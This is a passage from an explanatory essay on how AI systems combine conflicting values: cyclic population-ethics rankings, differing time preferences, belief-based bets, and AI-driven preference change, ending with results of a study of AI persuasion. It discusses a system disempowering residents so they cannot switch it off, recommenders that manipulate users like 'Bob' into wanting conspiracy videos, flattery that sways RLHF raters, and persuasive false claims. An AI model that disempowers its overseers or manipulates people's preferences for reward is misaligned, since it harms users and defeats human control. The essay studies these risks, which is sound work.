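With the four plans, n is 4. Suppose that inequality aversion, egalitarian dominance and dominance addition each fail with probability v. The chance that at least one of them fails is then at most 3v. Whenever all three hold, Raised is better than Start and the quality condition fails. Quality therefore fails with probability at least 1 − 3v. To make the largest of the four probabilities as small as possible, set the two expressions equal:

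v = 1 − 3v, so v = ¼.

Lowering v any further would push the quality condition's chance of failure above ¼.

Giving equal weight to four rankings achieves exactly this. Three are in the table above. The ranking by total welfare violates only quality, the ranking by average welfare violates only dominance addition, and the ranking by the welfare of the best-off person violates only inequality aversion. The fourth ranks the plans Equal, Mixed, Start, Raised and violates only egalitarian dominance. Each condition fails in one of the four rankings, so each has a 25% chance of failing.

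But hardly anyone would give the fourth ranking a weight of 25%, because it puts 1,010 people at 2 above 1,010 people at 3. If egalitarian dominance is certain, the other three conditions can't all hold, so at least one of them fails with a probability of ⅓ or more.

The longer the cycle, the smaller the doubt at each step can be. Suppose a cycle has 100 plans, and the system gives equal weight to 100 rankings that each break the cycle at a different link. It is then 99% sure that each plan is at least as good as the one before. If it accepts every change that passes a 95% threshold, it will move from the first plan to the last, even though it is 99% sure that the last plan is worse than the first.

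### Deciding under uncertainty

A partial ordering does not determine which option to choose when the options are unranked. Eckersley lists several possible responses but calls none of them ideal. They include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better action and treating the unranked options as equally good.

Treating unranked options as equally good is especially risky. If Mixed is unranked against the other plans, a system that does this may swap Start for Mixed and then Mixed for Equal, ending up with a plan that its own ordering ranks below Start. Doing nothing also has consequences, since a town that never adopts a plan may have no residents. And human supervisors may hold the same four principles that caused the problem.

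A system that assigns probabilities to the rankings could take the action most likely to be best if its margin over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. But if the four rankings are given equal weight, each plan has a 25% chance of being best, so the system would always ask. It could also choose at random among well-supported actions. Eckersley accepts that such a system will sometimes violate the principles, if only by inaction, but says it will at least not systematically favour some aims over others.

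Someone still has to choose the weights or decide which comparisons to leave open. That is also an ethical choice, and people may disagree about it as much as they do about the principles. So uncertainty can make a system less dogmatic, but its designers still face the disagreement that led Eckersley to propose using uncertainty.

### Accepting an unwelcome conclusion

Anyone willing to give up one of the conditions can still have a complete ranking. For example, people who rank populations by total welfare accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and their view is consistent. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that, on a broader definition of a repugnant conclusion, every candidate ranking implies one. If they are right, the fact that a ranking implies one is not much of a reason to reject it in favor of another.

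Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not remove the conflict, though. Arrhenius's later chapter, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), replaces the ban on that conclusion with a weaker condition and still derives an impossibility. Thomas found a mistake in the proof of Arrhenius's favoured theorem but proved a slightly weaker result. In a related theorem, other plausible conditions imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This says that for any number of excellent lives and any number of terrible ones, a population of the terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living would be better than a population of the excellent lives. Ranking populations by total welfare also implies this, so accepting it is still consistent, but fewer people will be comfortable with it than with the original conclusion.

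The philosopher Simon Knutsson holds that population ethics does have satisfactory answers. He attributes the disagreement to different intuitions and background ideas, such as whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. Anyone who thinks it can't will reject some of the conditions in Arrhenius's theorems. This does not help with the four plans, since nobody in them has a bad life, but it shows that a condition that seems obvious to one theorist may seem plainly wrong to another.

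The conflict may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers the possibility that rival principles recommend the same policy. If every principle under consideration favours preventing a famine, an AI system can prevent it without settling which principle is right. This offers less reassurance about advanced AI, which might be able to influence how many people or digital minds ever exist.

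### Certainty and disempowering others

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about why uncertainty might make powerful systems safer. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are mathematically certain will, in all or almost all cases, try to disempower others. An agent that is sure how events should unfold has a reason to remove anyone who might interfere. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

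He proves neither conjecture. In support, he cites writers who trace totalitarian politics to moral certainty, which is suggestive but is only limited evidence of how an AI system would behave. He also allows for exceptions to the conjecture about certainty, such as an objective designed to preserve all other agents, though he isn't sure that anyone could define one.

The conjecture about uncertainty has a large exception. Control over land, energy and computers is useful for almost any objective. Suppose a system has no idea which of the four rankings is right, but under each one it could carry out its preferred plan more reliably if the residents could not switch it off. Its uncertainty about the rankings then gives it no reason to preserve their ability to do so. The residents would count as a threat to a wide range of objectives because they could stop the system, and the conjecture would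 permit it to disempower them. Uncertainty protects them only if some of the objectives the system takes seriously give weight to the residents' control, or if it expects to learn something from them that it could not learn otherwise.

Eckersley's argument seems to have received few direct replies. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, restates it as part of a broader argument that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but does not test the conjectures.

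## Combining people who discount the future differently

A fixed group of people can agree on how good each day would be but disagree about how much later days should count. If an AI system chooses a plan by adding up their scores for each one, and reconsiders its choice every day, this disagreement alone can make it abandon every plan it chooses.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. These could be the objectives of two people who share a robot, an impatient one who wants it to play and a patient one who wants it to work. Seen from the first day, the coming days are worth:

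| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Work | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.2187 |

Play is worth more than work on day 1 but less on every later day. Always playing scores 1.00 in total and always working scores 3.00. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20.

If the agent replans the same way on day 2, its table looks just as it did on day 1, with play ahead for the current day. So it plays again and puts off work until day 3. This repeats every day, so the agent plays forever and gets 1.00, the worst of the three results, although it always meant to start work the next day.

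### Why the group cannot have one discount factor

The economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has little choice but to add up its members' scores, as the agent does. His theorem assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, perhaps plus a constant.

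Pareto indifference implies that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two options. Each member's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two options, and the same must be true of the group's utility. So when the rule for combining members' utilities is applied to their averages, it must give the average of its results for the two options. Multiplication fails this test. If one option gives two people utilities of 4 and 0 and the other gives them 0 and 4, both products are 0, so the group's utility for the toss should also be 0. But the toss gives each person 2, and the product of those is 4. Weighted sums pass the test, though the theorem does not determine the weights.

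Pitis applies Harsanyi's theorem to choices over time. He assumes the expected utility axioms, dynamic consistency, Pareto indifference, and some technical conditions. He then proves that if a group's members have Markovian rewards with different discount factors, no Markovian reward can represent the group's preferences.

Suppose the group had a single discount factor, G, and gave work and play a fixed weight of 1 each. Dynamic consistency requires it to rank tomorrow's possible futures today as it will rank them tomorrow, so today's score for those futures must rise by G whenever tomorrow's score rises by 1. The impatient person counts an extra point of play tomorrow as 0.5 today, so G must be 0.5. But the patient person counts an extra point of work tomorrow as 0.9 today, so G must also be 0.9, which is a contradiction. Changing the weights does not help, because a person's weight multiplies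 both today's and tomorrow's scores and cancels out, unless the weight is zero, in which case the group ignores that person.

Both people in this example care only about the future, yet combining their wishes produces a target that depends on history. The official who set closing times for the polls, by contrast, needed a memory because she wanted to treat two districts alike.

### Weights that shrink at different rates

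The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed. Pitis's repair is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, and the agent compares:

- working from now on: 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70
- playing once more, then working: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68

The agent starts work, as it planned. In effect, it keeps using the table from day 1 instead of drawing up a new one each morning. It has to remember only one number for each objective (the compact record mentioned in the discussion of states and histories). If the discount factors never change, it needs to remember only the date.

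The theorem is a rather weak argument for judging futures by their history, because the agent needs to know how much time has passed but not whether anyone consented or whether people were free to leave.

Without memory, though, the agent cannot reach 3.20. It faces the same state every day, so a policy that depends only on the current state must always play, always work, or randomise with the same odds each day, and scores at most 3.00. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) proves more generally that such policies can fall short of the best total welfare when a system serves several people with different discount factors. It also shows that computers can find suitable strategies efficiently if those factors are not too close together. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the patient person's relative weight passes 1,000 to 1 after 12 steps, but with 0.9 and 0.89 this takes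 619 steps.

### Consistency, unanimity and dictatorship

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) studied people who share one stream of consumption but have different discount factors. Without assuming that the group adds up scores, they showed that any smooth collective utility function that is time-consistent and respects unanimous preferences must use one member's discount factor. If no two members have the same factor, that member is a dictator. Unlike in Arrow's theorem, who the dictator is can depend on the members' preferences.

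A group that compromises by averaging its members' discount factors can override a preference they all share. Suppose Ines cares only about the present (factor 0), Omar cares about all periods equally (factor 1), and the group uses 0.5. The table adapts Jackson and Yariv's example, with utility equal to the amount consumed.

| Consumption in three periods | Ines (0) | Omar (1) | Factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
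| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 31 | 17 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 29 | 17.25 |

Ines and Omar both prefer the second stream to the first, Ines for the extra unit at the start and Omar for the larger total. Averaging their discount factors reverses this ranking. With the average factor of 0.5, the gains in the first and third periods are worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the loss worth 3 in the second. If there were only two periods, averaging would have preserved their shared preference.

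Voting does not help either. If a third resident actually has a factor of 0.5, two-to-one majorities prefer the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over unrestricted streams produces cycles whenever no majority shares the same discount factor, so the median voter does not settle the matter as they would for the size of a reservoir.

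Groups that do add up scores with fixed weights become inconsistent in a predictable way called present bias, in which they are patient about the distant future but impatient about today. In another of Jackson and Yariv's examples, Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has 0.8. Their joint total is 20 if they each get 10 points today and 19.5 if they each get 15 tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options move back by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) describes the same problem for a firm that sets dividends for shareholders with different discount rates, even if it just averages their valuations.

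The bias arises because the impatient members' weights shrink faster, so the patient ones dominate comparisons between distant dates. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit t years away gets the weight 1/(1 + t). A one-year delay then halves the value of an immediate benefit but reduces the value of a benefit nine years away by only about 9%. Psychologists call this curve hyperbolic discounting and have often found it in individuals. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person may behave this way because she is balancing several motives, each consistent.

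#### Two meanings of consistency

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency demands too much. They separate three properties:

- Time consistency: if a plan is best today, the rest of it is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the ranking of possible futures does not depend on the date.
- Stationarity: today's ranking of two futures stays the same if both start one period later, with the same thing happening first.

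Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes account of different discount factors cannot have stationary preferences, so it must also give up time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance, so their group had to be time-inconsistent. If the weights may depend on the date, the group can be time-consistent. Millner and Heal prove that, for weighted sums, this happens exactly when each person's weight shrinks in proportion to their own discount factor, which is the same rule as Pitis's.

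Their example shows why someone might want such weights. Ada and Bertha are identical twins who inherit a fortune at 60, which a planner divides equally between them. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and ten years later Ada has spent most of her share. A time-invariant planner looks only at the future, sees two women with equal claims, and moves some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A time-consistent planner leaves the savings alone. Most people would probably side with the second planner, since Ada has already enjoyed her share.

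Shrinking weights are mathematically equivalent to giving each twin a constant weight and counting her whole life since the inheritance. So Ada's smaller weight at 70 reflects how she valued her later years when the planner divided the money, and is not a penalty for impatience. The equivalence also makes it a little easier to see why a forward-looking target fails.

#### The laboratory experiment

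Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others, in experiments they later published in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty subjects made a series of choices for groups of three. With real delays, the subjects' own impatience would have affected their choices, so the researchers used coloured tokens with different exchange rates to represent dates. For a member with a discount factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents.

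In one pair of choices, the first two group members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount whatever the subject chose. The subject could give the group 105 blue tokens, worth 105 cents to each of the first two members, or 160 red tokens one step later, worth 32 cents to the first and 144 to the second. Blue had the higher total, 210 cents to 176. When both options were delayed by one step, the blue tokens were worth about 21 and 95 cents and the red about 6 and 130, so red had the higher total, 136 to 116. More than a third of the subjects switched from blue to red in this way. Across all such pairs, three-quarters of the subjects showed present bias and only one subject was consistent.

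Millner and Heal point out that these were one-off choices between fixed streams. The choices show that the subjects' preferences were not stationary, as expected of anyone who takes both members into account. To test whether planners keep to their plans, the experimenters would have had to pay out the first period and then ask again. The better evidence on real groups comes from a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. Millner and Heal read its data as strong evidence against a single household discount factor with fixed weights, and as considerable support for a consistent plan with changing weights.

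### The first period decides for everyone

Shrinking weights keep a plan stable by fixing everyone's future influence at the start. In the example of work and play, the patient person's weight after ten days is 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 times the impatient person's. The impatient person therefore has almost no say in what happens on day 11, even though she hardly cared about that day on day 1 but cares about it fully once it arrives.

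She at least had a say on day 1, but in a society that lasts for centuries, most people are born after the weights are set. Pitis recognises that under full dynamic consistency, what is decided in the first period holds forever. Anyone who worries about lock-in should therefore be wary of a system that never departs from its original plan, even if the plan gave fair weight to everyone alive when it was made.

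Giving later generations equal treatment conflicts with the Pareto condition if that condition covers only the living. Suppose a city can use 100 units of water now or leave 105 for the next generation, and every resident has a discount factor of 0.9 or less. The 105 units are worth at most 94.5 to any resident, so they all prefer to use the water now. The Pareto condition then requires the city to use it, although the city should leave it if each generation counts equally.

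One can weaken the Pareto condition to apply only when people in every generation agree. The next generation would presumably want the 105 units, so there would be no unanimous preference to respect. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) cites a modified condition by Feng and Ke that is compatible with ordinary discounting by individuals. The same paper separately notes that, with infinitely many generations, patience conflicts with the requirement that a gain to any one generation must count for something. A planner who ranks futures by long-run average welfare is as patient as possible, but an extra 10 points for one generation adds only 10/n to the average over n generations, which approaches zero as n grows.

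Pitis also discusses "historical discounting", which applies a discount to the past as well as the future. As an illustration, suppose three generations live for one period each, and each of them halves the weight of a period for every step between it and their own. The weight of each period then depends on whose view counts:

| Whose view counts | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
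| The first generation's | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three, looking only forward | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| All three, looking forward and back | 1.75 | 2 | 1.75 |

If the first generation decides alone, its own period counts four times as much as the last generation's. If all three generations have a say but none cares about the past, the last generation counts most, because the earlier ones cared about it too. If each generation discounts the past as well as the future, the combined weights are close together, but they conflict with the first generation's unanimous wishes. Its members would rather have 1 point themselves than leave 1.5 to their children, while the combined weights favour the children by 3 to 1.75.

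#### Whether plans have to be consistent

Dynamic consistency seems like plain good sense in the example of work and play, where the agent that lacks it gets the worst result. Foresight alone would not help that agent, because even if it knows that it will play tomorrow, playing today still scores 0.5 and working scores 0.3. It would have to bind itself on day 1. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups generally need a commitment device of this kind to avoid reversing their decisions.

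But the case for consistency assumes that the same agent, or the same group, makes the plan and lives with the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* remarks that someone who has changed so much that none of her concerns last may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices. The same can be true of successive generations. In Millner and Heal's second example, a country finds an oil field that will last for generations, and in each period the citizens then alive decide how much to extract. Each generation is likely to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, as a time-invariant planner would. Millner and Heal are describing what people will do and don't claim that it is right.

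If each generation decides afresh, every one may postpone saving the oil, just as the agent postpones work. If the first generation binds the rest, later generations have no say. A city that lets an AI system manage its water for 200 years would have to choose how much of each problem to accept. For example, it could bind itself for ten years at a time, which would prevent procrastination from day to day but not from decade to decade.

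### People who expect different things

The weights may also have to change if people discount the future identically but disagree about facts. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice believes there is a 90% chance the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance it will look green. Bob believes the reverse.

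If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice everything when the cake looks red and Bob everything when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proved that no robot with fixed weights can carry out this policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her everything only if r is at least ⅔. By the same reasoning, it gives Bob everything only if r is at most ⅓, and no fixed r meets both conditions.

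The rule that works multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has observed so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for splitting it. When people share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights. Desai and colleagues describe the changing weights as settling a bet, in which the person who predicts better gets more of what she wants.

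It is unclear whether anyone should want an AI system to settle such bets. The split gives Alice and Bob a total of 40 points, while the bet gives them 30 whatever the colour. They accept the bet only because each is confident that the other is wrong, and the Pareto condition has much less appeal when unanimity depends on contradictory beliefs. The model also assumes that each already knows what the other believes and sees no reason to change their mind. The bet can also run for a long time. After two such observations in Alice's favour, her weight is 81 times Bob's. In a city, residents who forecast badly would gradually lose their influence over questions unrelated to forecasting.

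Sometimes people discount the future differently because their forecasts differ. Suppose one resident discounts by 0.5 because she thinks the city has an even chance of surviving each year, and another discounts by 0.9 because he puts the chance at 90%. Each year that the city survives, the betting rule multiplies their weights by 0.5 and 0.9, exactly as Pitis's repair does. The second resident gains influence because the city's survival supports his forecast. But if the first resident simply prefers to have things sooner, the city's survival is not evidence against her, and the case for reducing her weight depends entirely on the value of sticking to the plan.

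### One discount factor for everyone

A fixed group whose members all have the same discount factor avoids the conflict Jackson and Yariv found. It can average its members' scores for each period and discount the averages. This method is consistent, respects unanimity and ignores nobody. Conflicts between generations remain, since residents who all have a factor of 0.9 would still rather use 100 units of water now than leave 105 for their successors. Pitis leaves open whether there is one "objective" discount factor that people ought to share.

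Some differences in how people discount the future look like mistakes. A person who keeps putting off a dentist's appointment and regretting it might be glad to have a more patient system manage her diary. Other differences are reasonable. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate, based on Canadian couples, that when a husband is 65, his wife's remaining life expectancy is about 50% longer than his. She has good reason to care more than he does about their savings in 20 years' time, and it would be odd to tell either of them that their discount factor is wrong.

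Imposing a common discount factor can also override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose two residents have factors of 0.5 and 0.6. Both would rather have 10 points now than 15 next year, because the 15 points are worth only 7.5 to one and 9 to the other today. A system that uses 0.9 for everyone assigns the 15 points a value of 13.5 and makes both residents wait.

This objection is strongest when the benefits go to the people who are discounting. How much someone values her own old age is a different question from how much she thinks the city should care about people not yet born. Millner and Heal make this distinction in their model of the oil field, where one welfare function uses each citizen's discount factor for her own life and disregards her opinion on how much later generations matter. They concede that this is paternalistic if people enjoy the thought of their descendants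 doing well. An AI system could make the same distinction by applying each resident's own factor to her pension and a common one to the reservoir. It would still have to combine different discount factors whenever one budget paid for both.

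## Preferences that the AI can change

Under the fixed-preference assumption, people keep wanting the same things while an AI system carries out its plan, even if they discount the future differently from one another. The assumption fails when the system's actions change what people want, for instance when a video service recommends a conspiracy video and the viewer then wants to watch more of them. Such a system can raise its score either by giving people what they already want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

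An AI can change people's preferences without arguing with anyone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US elections, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

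### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues model such situations as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has the usual states and actions, plus a set of "cognitive states" that the person may be in. A cognitive state, written θ (theta), covers anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person may score an event differently in different cognitive states. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

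A policy is optimal for a particular θ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward under θ's reward function. The process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, an AI system repeatedly decides (say, once a day) whether to show Bob conspiracy videos. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day. If it does nothing, he keeps his original views or returns to them. By his original preferences, a day with the videos scores −100 and a day without them scores 10. By a conspiracy theorist's preferences, a day with them scores 100 and a day without them scores −100. Here are the totals for three days if Bob starts with his original views.

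| Whose preferences count | Never show the videos | Show them every day |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob's | −300 | 300 |
| Those Bob holds on each day | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Original Bob would want the system never to show him the videos, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracy-theorist Bob would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

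### Scoring by current preferences

Scoring each day by the preferences Bob holds on that day seems natural, since he is the one living through it. Under this rule, the system leaves him alone if it plans only one or two days ahead, but with a plan of three or more days it scores higher by converting him, because his later enjoyment outweighs his initial objection.

The problem extends beyond Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for finite models without chance, in which a person's preferences can change in only one way, permanently, and only if the system takes a certain action. If she could be more satisfied on average after the change than she could be without it, then every policy that is optimal over a long enough period changes her preferences.

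They also imagine a robot that helps someone play the cooking game Overcooked, in which each soup takes three onions but only one plate. At first the player enjoys delivering only plates, but she comes to enjoy whatever she does often. The robot can score higher by blocking the plates until she comes to enjoy delivering onions, because there are three times as many onions to deliver.

Concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, by 100 points to 30, assumes that both Bobs score on the same scale. If original Bob objected more strongly and scored the first day at −1,000, a system that planned 13 days ahead would still get a higher total by converting him. He could prevent this by objecting more strongly to longer plans, but the other Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the model has no rule for where this should stop.

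Scoring by current preferences can even override a preference that every version of a person shares. In another of the paper's examples, inaction scores 5 points and influence 0 under the person's original preferences, and 25 and 20 under the altered ones. Both versions would rather the system never influenced them. Over three days, inaction earns 15 points, while influencing the person on the first two days and stopping on the third earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Scoring this way therefore violates the Pareto condition, applied to versions of one person instead of to several people.

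Making the system plan less far ahead helps with Bob but not with clickbait, because clickbait gets its views at once and a system with a short horizon doesn't account for people's later disappointment. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is in effect planning. Suppose a video service always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and keeps retraining its prediction model on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are good enough, the service ends up with the same policy that long-term planning would have chosen.

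### Scoring by original preferences

If the system scores every day by the preferences Bob had when he started using it, it has no reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he was already one at the start, the system scores highest by keeping him one, and by converting him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", which is lock-in on the scale of a single person. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not free him, because he would probably ask for more of the same.

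Judging outcomes by a person's original preferences doesn't always prevent an AI from influencing that person either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him from quitting, even though every step of that life scores −10 by the preferences he has as a poet.

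### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | Influence it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each moment | Any that brings enough satisfaction later | Converts Bob if it plans at least three days ahead |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Any that leaves the person approving | Converts Bob even if there is only one day |
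| Initial reward | Those the person holds at the start | Any that serves the starting preferences | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the system | Any that serves those preferences | Makes Derek a poet; ignores any improvement in preferences that the system helps to bring about |
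| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person holds at each moment | None, since preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves only inaction; cannot help people who want to change |
| Myopic reward | Those the person holds now, one step ahead | Any that pays off at once | Shows clickbait; cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Any that serves that set | Someone must choose the set, and serving it may turn the person against it |
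| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | Only influence that no version of the person finds worse than inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

Developers already use something like several of these, usually without having chosen between them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. The usual form of RLHF resembles final reward, because raters compare answers after reading them, and so after any flattery has influenced them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged reward. The matches are approximate, since most training methods were not designed with changing preferences in mind.

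### Influence that no version of the person opposes

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal for permitting some influence without deciding which kinds are legitimate. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total is at least as high as that of doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to hold. The system must choose a policy that passes this test and is efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by some set of preferences and at least as good by all the rest.

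Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor the cook would prefer that the system encourage cooking, and Taylor the teacher would prefer that it encourage teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, but it must not leave Taylor stuck.

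In Bob's case, the system is only allowed to do nothing. Any policy that ever shows him the videos scores lower than inaction by his original preferences, so original Bob in effect vetoes it. Derek's case ends the same way, because Derek the unhappy poet also has a veto. When people's possible selves disagree about almost everything the system could do, inaction may be the only policy left, because it can't score lower than itself.

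Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which would make alignment trivial. Taylor's case is a counterexample, because inaction there fails the efficiency condition. But Kanwal and Tran's practical worry is sound, and it gets worse as systems become more persuasive. Any preferences that a system could instil can block an action, even if the system would never instil them. If a system could make Bob loathe vegetables, the preferences he would then have could block healthy recipes.

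ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks dubious. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always falls one short of his target, so a system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie would prefer that he drink more, so ParetoUD allows the policy. But judged by the preferences he holds at the time, his daily score falls from −1 to −5. The loss doesn't count because each reward function scores what happens to Charlie, not which preferences he ends up with. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess, and suggest that future models let people express preferences about how they change.

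Inaction is not always easy to identify, either. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, but admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Eight candidates and no impossibility theorem

The examples show that each of the eight notions sometimes leads to influence that seems wrong or to excessive caution. Carroll and colleagues judged which influence seems wrong, and they say that readers may disagree. The comparison does not prove that no notion can succeed. A notion outside the eight might do better, and it need not add up scores over time as they all do.

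In another example from the paper, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she is energised and scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet any rule based only on these scores must treat the two alike. For anyone who holds both judgments, every possible rule of this kind gets one of the cases wrong.

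The argument depends on how much the model leaves out. A rule that distinguished encouragement from misinformation might treat Bob and Diana differently. But such a rule would require deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate, a question ParetoUD was meant to avoid. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people often manage to help friends whose wishes change.

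### Why a record of preferences does not settle the matter

Designers can record preferences in the state, just as they can record the past. "Bob is a conspiracy theorist" then becomes a fact about the world like any other, and a single reward function covers every case.

The designers must again choose whose preferences count when they write that function. On the day the videos convert Bob, the record contains his views from before and after. The day scores −100 by his earlier views and 100 by his later ones, and the function has to use one of these scores or some mixture of them. If the designers use whatever preferences Bob has at the time, they have chosen real-time reward, perhaps without noticing.

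Recording the whole history, including every change in preferences, does not help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can turn any way of scoring histories into an ordinary reward, so it gives no reason to prefer one way of scoring to another.

### How strongly AI systems can change views

How much this matters depends partly on how far AI systems can persuade people. The largest recent test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. They included 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion.

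In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared each shift in agreement with the shift among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

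| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans.

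The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

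In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments to rate the same positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

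This fading is only partly reassuring. Bob also recovers as soon as the system stops showing him the videos, which is why a system that scores by current preferences shows them to him every day. People may talk to an AI system daily for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

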